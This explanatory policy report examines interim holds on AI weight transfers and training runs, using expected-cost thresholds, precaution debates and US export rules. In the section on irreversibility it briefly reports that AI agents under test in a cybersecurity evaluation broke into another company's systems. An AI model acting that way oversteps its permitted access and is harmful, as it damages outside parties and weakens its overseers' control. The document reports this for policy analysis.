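# Interim holds on transfers of AI model weights and on large training runs

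## What an interim hold is and what it would stop

An interim hold is a short, time-limited order to stop an activity while someone examines it, issued before any finding of wrongdoing. Customs officers do something similar when they detain a parcel to inspect it, as do banks when they freeze a payment that looks like fraud. In artificial intelligence, an interim hold would stop the transfer of a model's weights or a large training run. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to answer questions. A large training run is the computation that produces those numbers, which often lasts weeks and occupies many thousands of specialised chips.

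### The four features of a hold

A hold is temporary, so the order carries a date on which it lapses unless someone renews it. It is based on suspicion or risk rather than proof, typically after a flag, which is a signal that marks one transfer or training run for examination, such as the discovery that a recipient's office address is a mailbox. Whoever orders the hold makes no finding of guilt, and a company that obeys does not admit wrongdoing. To end the hold, the examiners may release the activity, allow it on conditions (for example, that the file goes only to a named data centre), or refer the matter to a process that can impose a lasting restriction, such as a licence refusal or a court injunction.

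OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, applies a similar rule to its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing, and page the company's safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The post sets no deadline for restarting. That is tolerable while the company that decides to pause also bears the consequences of the delay, but would be much less so if a government gave the order.

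### Bans, licences, penalties and voluntary pauses

A ban requires no suspicion of anyone in particular and has no end date. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Someone can oppose stopping the whole field and still want a power to stop particular projects. This is roughly the position of Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also proposes that the government be able to block frontier training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

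The same essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. This would apply to every such model, whether or not anyone had raised a concern, so it is not a hold either. It is meant to slow AI development in general. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of that length, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that delaying one early-stage training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a hold of a few days or weeks would do very little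 to slow AI development in general, and that its value would have to come from what the examiners learn during it and what they can then do about it.

Where the law requires a licence, an activity is unlawful until an official approves it, and the applicant has to make the case, whereas an activity subject to a hold is lawful until someone stops it and may continue once the hold lapses. In US export law, a licence requirement can work much like a hold, because the Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter notifies the company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. One such letter worked like a hold in June 2026, when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*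 reported that Commerce withdrew the controls after a review.

Penalties follow a finding that a company broke the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the companies that own or rent out the chips on which developers train models, restrict a customer's access after identifying a violation. An interim hold would restrict access in the same way but earlier, when the provider or the regulator has signs of a possible violation but has not established one. A hold can cost a company as much as a fine would, which is a reason to keep it short, but that cost is a side effect and does not imply blame.

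Developers have also stopped their own training. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A voluntary pause may look just like a hold from the outside, but the developer can end it, whereas under an interim hold somebody else would set the terms of release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. The post also grants that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share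 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the pause was probably real. That disclosure does not answer the objection about who decides.

### Weights, training runs and remote access

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Harvard Law Review calls the two together "the entire, functioning model". A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model, copy it, or train it further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, all without the developer's permission or knowledge.

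Training begins with weights that are close to random. In the first stage, pretraining, the computer predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. People in the field call the computing power used in training "compute", and they measure the size of a run in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

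The chips for a large training run have generally had to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these clusters contain thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Many developers rent this capacity from a cloud company because building it is expensive, while others own their data centres or have a close partnership with a company that does.

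With that many chips, some fail during almost any long run. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and the other data the training program needs to resume from that point. After a failure, they load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. A developer can use the same procedure to stop a run on purpose and resume it later.

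Most people who use an advanced model never receive its weights. They have remote access, sending requests over the internet to the developer's machines and getting back answers. The developer can end that access at any time by switching the service off. A customer with remote access can still build an imitation of the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, but this practice, called distillation, takes considerable effort. The term "weight transfer" excludes remote access because a weight transfer hands over the model itself.

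### Who could stop a transfer or a run

Four sorts of organisation stand at points where one or both activities could stop, though their reach differs a good deal.

| | Weight transfer | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refuses to send the files, or keeps them on isolated machines | Stops the run and saves a checkpoint |
| Compute provider | Locks the customer's storage or blocks outgoing traffic | Cuts off access to the chips |
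| Network operator | Cuts a connection, usually without knowing what it carries | Can do little once the data are in place |
| Customs or export authority | Detains a drive at the border, or orders a company not to export | Has little direct hold on a run that crosses no border |

The developer has the most direct control over its transfers and training runs and knows the most about them. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI suspended the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. So developers have the technical ability to stop. But a developer that wants to make a questionable transfer has no reason to block it, and one whose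 systems have already been breached may not know that a transfer is happening.

A compute provider is a more independent point of control, and a better one for training than for transfers. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot verify details such as what sort of material went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore find and halt a large run, but could not by itself tell a dangerous run from a harmless one of the same size. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when the developer and provider are the same company, but an order to cut off the developer would then go to the developer itself.

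Network operators see even less. Companies normally encrypt valuable files before sending them, so an operator can see only how much data is moving, when, and between which addresses. A terabyte of weights looks much like a terabyte of video or routine backup. Customs officers can detain a physical drive if they know which traveller or parcel to look for. An export authority can cover more transfers because it can order a company not to send the files instead of intercepting them, but it depends on the company to obey.

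### A copy cannot be called back

A completed transfer of model weights is, for practical purposes, permanent. Copying the file creates a second one that works just as well. A court may order the recipient to delete it, and an honest recipient may do so, but inspecting one machine cannot establish that there isn't another copy elsewhere.

An electronic transfer can also be quick. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over 13 minutes to send. On a line a tenth as fast, it takes about two and a quarter hours. OpenAI's internal rule gives staff 30 minutes to decide whether a flag is false, and at the higher speed the whole model would be sent in less than half that time. A hold on an electronic transfer therefore has to take effect before the transfer starts or within minutes of its start.

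Authorities have more latitude with a training run, because a developer can stop it, save it and restart it on the same chips or on others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 28 August the company restarted a large reinforcement-learning run that it had held back until new security requirements were in place. This example is slightly weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's post ten days earlier had called its largest run on hold "planned", so the run may never have been under way. The two-week pause is better evidence. It covered some of the training of Astra, a model then in development, and by 1 September OpenAI was preparing Astra for release. Stopping did have drawbacks, as the company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

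Much of the argument for acting before there is proof depends on this difference between training runs and transfers. An official unsure about a training run can often wait a day for better information and still be able to stop the run, but a transfer may be complete by then.

The contrast has limits. A run can do harm before any weights are transferred, as OpenAI found when agents under test in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Every checkpoint is also a file of weights. If a hold stops the chips but not the transfer of checkpoints, the developer or a thief can take the latest one elsewhere and continue training, so a hold on a training run probably needs to cover the saved copies too.

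Interim holds are being debated in 2026 because the US government has already restricted two models at short notice and the head of a leading developer has asked for a legal power to block frontier training. Who should order a hold is still disputed. A draft bill from Anthropic would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

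Any scheme of interim holds has to answer four questions:

- What justifies stopping a company before anyone has shown that it did wrong?
- Which facts about a transfer or a run should trigger a hold?
- Who reviews the order, and how does it end?
- How often would holds fall on harmless activity or miss the harmful kind, and what would the mistakes and the delays cost?

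## When a hold can be justified before any finding of wrongdoing

Judges regularly stop people from doing things that may turn out to be lawful. Someone who sues can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side until the trial, and the judge has to decide on incomplete evidence. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman, 2007) describes a trade-off between accuracy and efficacy. A judge who waits for all the evidence will decide more accurately, but by then part of the outcome may be irreversible. An official considering an interim hold faces much the same trade-off.

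### The rule for preliminary injunctions

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges deciding whether to issue an order before trial choose whichever course risks the smaller irreparable loss of rights. *Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987), an article critical of the idea, reproduces his example. A poor man claims that a welfare agency owes him another $20 a month, which is worth $32 to him because he could use it to buy food in bulk. The trial is five months away, and neither side could recover its losses afterwards. The man stands to lose $160 if the judge refuses to order the payments until trial, and the agency stands to lose $100 if the judge orders them. The judge thinks the man has a 40% chance of winning. Refusing therefore carries an expected loss of $64 (40% of $160), and granting the order carries one of $60 (60% of $100), so under Leubsdorf's rule the judge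 should grant it even though the man will probably lose his case.

Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, expressed this as a formula. Hospital Products, a maker of surgical staplers, had cut off its distributor, which sued and won an injunction restoring the arrangement until trial. Judge Posner, writing for the federal appeals court that upheld the order, said a judge should grant such an injunction only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties can be added to either side.

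Posner did not offer the formula as a new legal standard. The same court soon called it a shorthand that judges should use only after the plaintiff has met the traditional requirements, such as showing a danger of irreparable harm.

### Adapting the rule to a hold

For an interim hold, let p be the chance that the flagged activity is harmful and H the harm it would do, in dollars. Let q be the share of that harm that a hold would avert, and C the cost of holding a harmless activity. An official should then order the hold if

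p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm that the hold averts on average, and the right side is the average cost of stopping something harmless. Solving for p gives the threshold, the chance of harm above which a hold pays:

p > C ÷ (q × H + C)

In Posner's formula, P is the chance that one party is legally in the right. Here p is the chance of harm, which can be high for a lawful transfer and low for an unlawful one. Most of the harm, H, also falls on people outside the dispute, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

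The factor q has no counterpart in Posner's formula, which in effect assumes that an injunction prevents all the harm at stake. A hold on a weight transfer prevents harm only if the examiners recognise a dangerous transfer in time, they can stop it for good, and the recipient cannot get a similar model elsewhere. If the chances of these are 70%, 90% and 80%, q is about 0.5. Nobody has measured such chances. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) starts from the observation that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risks remains uncertain, so it would be rash to assume a high q.

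The rule also assumes that holding a harmful activity causes no loss. That is reasonable for a transfer to a thief, but a training run could produce a model that is both useful and dangerous, and delaying the useful part is a loss. To count that loss in full, an official can replace (1 − p) × C with C, which raises the threshold slightly.

Lichtman would also correct for gains that a wrong order can give someone and that no court will reverse. If an authority wrongly holds one developer's training run, its competitors may gain weeks on it. That prospect would give them a reason to report suspicions they do not have, so the authority should probably assign a lower p to a competitor's tip than to the same tip from someone with nothing to gain.

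### Two worked thresholds

All the figures in these examples are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously.

Suppose a flagged weight transfer would do $10 billion of harm if it is dangerous, a hold would avert half of that, and holding a harmless transfer costs $10 million. Under the expected-cost rule, a hold is justified if the probability that the transfer is dangerous is above $10 million divided by $5.01 billion, or about 0.2%. At that threshold, the authority would hold 500 harmless transfers for each dangerous one, and the harm averted would equal the cost of the harmless holds.

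Suppose a training run would do the same $10 billion of harm, but the authorities could prevent most of it without a hold by stopping the run later. If q is 0.05 and holding a harmless run costs $70 million, the threshold is $70 million divided by $570 million (the $70 million plus 5% of $10 billion), or about 12%. At that threshold, roughly seven harmless runs are held for each dangerous one. Counting the cost of delaying the dangerous run too would raise the threshold to 14%.

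| Change to the figures | Threshold for the transfer | Threshold for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 12% |
| H is $1 billion | 2% | 58% |
| H is $100 billion | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| q is one-fifth as large | 1% | 41% |
| C is three times as large | 0.6% | 30% |

The transfer threshold never exceeds 2%, while the training threshold ranges from just over 1% to more than half. An official can therefore be quite wrong about H or q and still be right to hold a suspicious transfer, but the decision to hold a training run may depend on which estimate the official believes.

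If H is uncertain but the official can attach probabilities to its possible values, the rule uses the average. A small chance of an enormous loss can account for most of that average. If H has a 99% chance of being $1 billion and a 1% chance of being $1 trillion, the average is about $11 billion, of which $10 billion comes from the unlikely case. The training threshold is then 11%, compared with 58% for someone who ignores the unlikely case. Much of the disagreement over holds on training may be about whether to count such unlikely losses.

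Multiplying an average q by an average H can also mislead. Suppose H is equally likely to be $1 billion or $19 billion, and a hold would avert a tenth of the smaller harm but none of the larger. The average H is still $10 billion and the average q is still 0.05, but the hold averts only $50 million on average, not the $500 million you get by multiplying them, and the threshold rises to 58%. This could easily happen if the most capable developers were also the hardest to stop.

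### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A hold on a transfer has a lower threshold than a hold on a training run, largely because nobody can recall a copy of the weights. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, analyzes the value of waiting before an irreversible step, using land development as its example. Waiting leaves a developer free to build in a wild valley later, while building there cannot be undone if the valley proves more valuable wild.

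Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An owner who develops in the first period is committed to developed land in the second, whatever it turns out to be worth. An owner who waits learns the facts and then picks the better use. If B₀ is the later benefit of wild land, B₁ the later benefit of developed land, and E an average over what might happen, the gain from choosing after learning the facts is

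E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, because the option chosen with the facts in hand is, on average, at least as good as the one that looked better beforehand. This holds even if the owner does not dislike risk. However, waiting means forgoing benefits in the meantime.

Suppose a transfer is worth $100 million if harmless and does $1 billion of damage if harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Releasing it today is worth $45 million on average, so an official who had to decide today would release it. If a week's examination would reveal whether the transfer is harmful, at a cost of $10 million if it is harmless, the official could wait and release it only if it is harmless, which would be worth $85.5 million on average. If the week would reveal nothing, waiting and then releasing the transfer would be worth $35.5 million, less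 than releasing it at once. Fisher also argues that postponing a decision gains nothing unless one learns something in the meantime, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition. An authority with no plan for examining a transfer therefore has little reason to hold it.

On the same figures, a hold is the worse choice for a training run that an authority can stop after a week, before it has done any harm. Letting the run start, examining it while it continues, and stopping it if it proves dangerous is worth $95 million, compared with $85.5 million for a hold. Learning whether the run is dangerous is just as valuable here, but the authority can do that without a hold.

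Lost training time is irreversible too. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. He distinguishes this from a loss of flexibility, which is the kind of irreversibility that matters in Fisher's model. A developer that loses a week keeps its flexibility in this sense, because it can still train its AI model.

### When the training hold has the better case

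This ranking reverses if a run can do its damage before the authority has another chance to stop it. In the last example, the hold becomes the better choice once a dangerous run would do more than $190 million of harm in its first week. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that harm can come before release. If a hold would avert half of the $10 billion harm in the earlier training example, instead of a twentieth, the threshold would fall from 12% to 1.4%. So a forecast that the finished model will be dangerous is a weak reason to stop a run today, much weaker than evidence that the model is already attacking other companies' systems.

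The case for a hold is weak for some transfers. If the weights are already public, stopping one more copy prevents almost no harm. With q at 0.001, the transfer threshold is 50%. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when a company is sending a model to people defending a hospital network during an attack. If that delay would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 17% even with q at 0.5.

A hold also has to do better than milder measures. *Calculus of Civil Procedure* discusses a later case, *Lawson Products v. Avnet*, in which an appeals court criticized Posner's formula for comparing granting an order with refusing it, while leaving out what kind or degree of order would be appropriate. Suppose that monitoring a training run closely costs $5 million and averts 4% of the harm, while a hold costs $70 million and averts 5%. The hold costs $65 million more and averts another 1% of the harm, so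 it is worth choosing over monitoring only if p is above 39%. Monitoring is likely to be the better first step for the many training runs that an authority can observe and stop.

### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle, which began in environmental law, supports acting against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for applying it to AI. The weak version of the principle holds that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein, a critic of the principle, accepts this version in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Stronger versions require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove first that it is safe. An interim hold needs only the weak version, since the activity may resume unless the examiners find a reason to restrict it.

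Sunstein also argues, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This principle fits holds quite closely, because a transfer hold is such an option, bought at the price C.

His main worry about precaution is that it also harms people. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he points out that removing the worst case from every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely. Strict regulation of genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Removing the worst cases from AI would sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. This is a good argument against an indefinite stop. For a short hold, it is mainly a reason for officials to count everyone who loses by the delay, including patients or customers who never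 hear of the order.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) defends early intervention by arguing that its costs are often "linear and additive", so a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes favour precaution. This seems roughly right for a hold of a few days, since two days of idle chips cost about twice as much as one. The argument is less convincing for a long hold, which might cause a young company to miss a funding round and fail.

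Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also weighs the consequences of the two kinds of mistake. His scheme includes a "wait-and-monitor" range, in which regulators and companies can learn more about those consequences through supervised trials. This option is attractive for a training run but seldom available for a weight transfer.

### Whether a large enough harm justifies anything

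If the training example counts human extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion, the threshold falls to about one in 700,000. The authority would then accept up to $50 trillion in losses from mistaken holds for each dangerous run it caught, and it should probably stop almost every large training run.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher whose work Sunstein discusses in the 2024 article, would apply this kind of reasoning only to credible threats. For holds, that would mean requiring evidence about the particular transfer or run, such as a recipient that has lied about its identity, before anyone multiplies by H. This requirement departs from the pure rule, and any exact cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Sunstein also notes a conceptual puzzle, since dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already assigns it a low probability. The requirement is still worth having, because without it the size of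 the imagined harm would decide the outcome regardless of the facts of the case.

A hold might itself raise the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction if stopping a safety-minded developer would let a careless one take the lead. An official who counts remote catastrophes as a reason for a hold also has to count those the hold might cause.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of harm

In his dissent from Posner's opinion, Judge Swygert complained that the majority never put numbers into its own formula, and he doubted that anyone could. He also asked "why bother?" if the formula added nothing to existing law. *Calculus of Civil Procedure* describes trial judges' attempts to apply the formula, including one judge who gave the probability of success as "a long shot" instead of a number.

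The article also shows how easily a choice of assumptions can decide the answer. It counts the poor claimant's extra $20 a month as only $20, because that is the price of the groceries it buys, whatever he feels they are worth. Both sides then have $100 at stake, the expected losses are $40 and $60, and the judge should refuse the order that Leubsdorf would have granted. An official who wanted to stop a developer could similarly justify a hold by choosing a large H.

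AI makes the difficulty worse. Sunstein's 2024 article concerns "Knightian" uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. He clearly thinks no one has a basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He also thinks that such pure uncertainty is rare. More often, people can at least give a range, and that may be enough for what he calls break-even analysis, in which they check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range.

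For transfers, a rough estimate of p would often be enough to justify a hold. If H is between $1 billion and $100 billion, q is between 0.1 and 0.5, and C is still $10 million, the threshold never exceeds about 9%. An official who is confident that p is at least 10% can therefore order the hold without settling the other figures. For training runs, with the same range for H, q between 0.01 and 0.2, and C at $70 million, the threshold runs from 0.3% to 88%, so whether a 10% chance of harm justifies a hold depends on the values of H and q.

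If officials cannot give even a range, they might adopt "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein sets out the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought this sensible. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hard to accept. A two-day hold on a transfer to an unknown recipient may come close to meeting these conditions because little is lost by waiting, but a long hold on a major training run does not, because there is much more to lose.

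The rule partly answers Swygert's question. It cannot give officials a probability they do not have, but they can use it to work out whether they need one. It is weakest where the threshold is very low, because few people can reliably tell a one-in-500 chance from a one-in-5,000 chance. One trial court that used Posner's formula thought its main virtue was making judges consider every factor instead of deciding the case on one or two.

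### Stopping a company that has done nothing wrong

Some holds will fall on innocent companies. Compensation, the usual answer to this problem, shifts the loss to someone else without removing it. In *American Hospital Supply*, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond from which Hospital Products could claim damages if it later won. A public fund could compensate companies for mistaken holds in the same way, but taxpayers would then bear the loss from the idle chips. C therefore belongs in the rule whether or not companies are compensated.

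The same case shows the limits of that reply. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. The judges disagreed about the cause, but Swygert thought the order may have helped to destroy a company whose value no bond could measure. A company that closes during a hold has suffered something very like a punishment, even if the order is not called one. For a small developer, C should include the risk that the hold will put it out of business.

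The prospect of a hold may also do some good before anyone orders one. Brooks and Schwartz, in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, criticise the conventional approach for overlooking how people behave beforehand when their rights are uncertain. Such people, they argue, consider the full benefits of their actions but discount the harm to others. A developer that expects a hold on any transfer to an unidentified recipient has a reason to check the recipient first. The conventional approach does not count that benefit, and the benefit does not justify a hold on a company that has already checked.

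### Rights as a limit

Another view is that an official needs legal authority for a hold, whatever the balance of harms. Brooks (2023) objects that balancing harms can let a court "ignore the law in favor of its own policy views". His example is the US government's vaccine-or-test rule, which reached the Supreme Court in January 2022. If the justices had been unsure of the law and had decided by weighing the harms, the government's power to impose the rule would have depended on a policy assessment for months, and then on the meaning of a statute once the trial court ruled.

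Lichtman is less persuaded that some rights have no price. Courts treat restrictions on speech as irreparable, which he calls "ridiculous" because an activist would often give up one demonstration for the money to stage ten. He is probably right about many activists. But the activist in his example agrees to the exchange, whereas a hold imposes it, and an official isn't entitled to take a right and pay afterwards just because its holder might have sold it.

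Rights would rule out some holds that pass the expected-cost test. An authority could not stop a company's training run because its chief executive had criticised the government, even if the run was risky enough to justify a hold on other grounds. Nor could it keep renewing a hold without giving the company a chance to answer. Many people who take rights seriously accept that a right may be overridden to prevent a large enough catastrophe, but then they must still decide how large H must be and how good the evidence for it must be. A two-day hold on one file, followed by a hearing, requires a much smaller exception to the company's rights than an open-ended order to stop training.

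## Which weight transfers would be flagged

Someone could flag a weight transfer because of what the developer is sending, who will receive it, how well the recipient protects it, or whether the transfer departs from the developer's normal traffic. The US government wrote the first three into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a regulation on exports of AI chips and models that was the first US export control on model weights. Officials never enforced the rule and it is no longer in force, but it shows how a government might define a transfer worth stopping.

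### The AI Diffusion Rule

US export law assigns controlled items classification numbers, which help determine whether a company needs a licence to send them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, created classification 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm King & Spalding explained that the control excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and all open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 58 days on 20,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion useful operations a second.

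The threshold could also rise. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a note that ties the threshold to the most advanced model whose weights are public. 4E091 did not cover a closed model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match that public model on widely used benchmarks. If matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence, even though it was above the original threshold. A developer could ask Commerce to confirm that its model fell outside the control.

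This made sense, because stopping a transfer prevents little harm if the recipient can download something just as good. But a closed model might be ordinary at most tasks and unusually good at breaking into computers, and an average over many benchmarks may not reveal that.

An exporter needed a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country, unless an exception applied. The main exception, License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), was for recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States or 18 other places, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The recipient could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and had to store the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. A Brazilian company therefore could not use the exception even for a data centre in Germany,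 though a German company could use it for one in Brazil. Officials would presume they should refuse a licence for transfers to companies from outside the listed places.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used certain chips subject to US export law. A foreign-produced model under the rule remained covered after further training or compression.

US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed places, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could work with the weights without a licence. A visiting researcher might not have qualified.

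The rule also added a 28th "red flag" to Commerce's list of warning signs for exporters. It applied when a cloud company helped train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places. Commerce worried that the customer would send the weights abroad without a licence, and that the cloud company would have aided the violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

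Red flag 28 did not stop anything by itself, but the cloud company would have had to ask its question while the model was still in training, perhaps weeks before there were finished weights to send. The red flag would also have applied to a good deal of innocent business, such as an Indian company's American subsidiary training a model for use only in the United States.

### Whether the rule still applies

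Lawyers and officials have described the rule's status differently, largely because that status changed. The rule took effect in January 2025, but Faegre Drinker told clients in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) that they did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. It wrote on its web page that it was announcing a rescission, but in the accompanying PDF that it was initiating one.

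An announcement like this does not repeal a regulation. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed the repeal. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still called the rescission "informal".

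The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, which had been unenforced since May 2025. The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed the provision on foreign-produced weights and License Exception AIA, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

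The new controls that Commerce summarises in the November rule cover chips, chip manufacture and data centres that rent out computing power, but not weights. An official who wanted to hold a weight transfer today would need a legal power other than 4E091.

### What the developer is sending

The developer knows how many weights a model has, how much compute went into it and how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities. A compute provider can estimate only the compute, and a network operator sees only the amount of data.

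The amount of data transferred is a poor guide to what a model can do. A model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight and half a terabyte at half a byte per weight, though it is essentially the same model. A newer model may also be more capable than an older one several times its size.

Nobody outside the company could tell from the traffic whether a file contains an obsolete research model or the company's best one, so flagging transfers by content depends on the developer's own records. The developer could register each file of weights with its training compute and test results, and have its systems check the register before a file leaves. This would be of little use against a developer that kept false records.

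### Who will receive it

Outsiders know more than the developer about the recipient of a transfer. The developer has the contract and the recipient's stated purpose, but company registries may show who owns the recipient, and intelligence agencies may know of links that appear in no registry. The US Commerce Department also publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports are restricted.

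Checking names against a list misses subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce issued an Affiliates Rule to apply these restrictions to any company that listed organisations own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so a company would be covered if one listed organisation owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. Commerce suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. A developer can still use the 50% test privately as a warning sign, though it will flag some subsidiaries that operate independently and miss companies that a listed organisation controls with a 49% stake.

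Sometimes the seller already knows why a customer should be flagged. Miller & Chevalier describe the case of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Commerce alleged that Cadence had reason to know that its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers spotted the connection and worked to end the relationship, but the company went on to export to another associated organisation. It pleaded guilty and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Cadence had flagged the customer by the time of the later exports, but nothing stopped those exports. A hold that also covered the customer's associates might have stopped them.

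A recipient's refusal to answer questions can also be a flag. Under the November rule, exporters of advanced chips must be able to provide information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight explain that if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, Commerce presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The same presumption would suit weight transfers, since an honest recipient can usually say who owns it. A privately held company may have commercial reasons to keep its owners secret, but it could disclose them to the examiners in confidence.

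The most common innocent explanation for a foreign recipient is probably cloud deployment. A developer that wants to serve customers in Asia quickly may place a copy of its model in a cloud company's data centre in Japan. Work by foreign staff can look similar, although an engineer who logs in from Toronto to a machine in California need not receive the weights at all. (Whether remote use of a model is itself an export is a separate dispute, which arose over the June 2026 order.)

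### How the recipient protects it

A careful, friendly recipient with poor security can lose the weights to someone else, so License Exception AIA depended on both who the recipient was and where it stored the weights.

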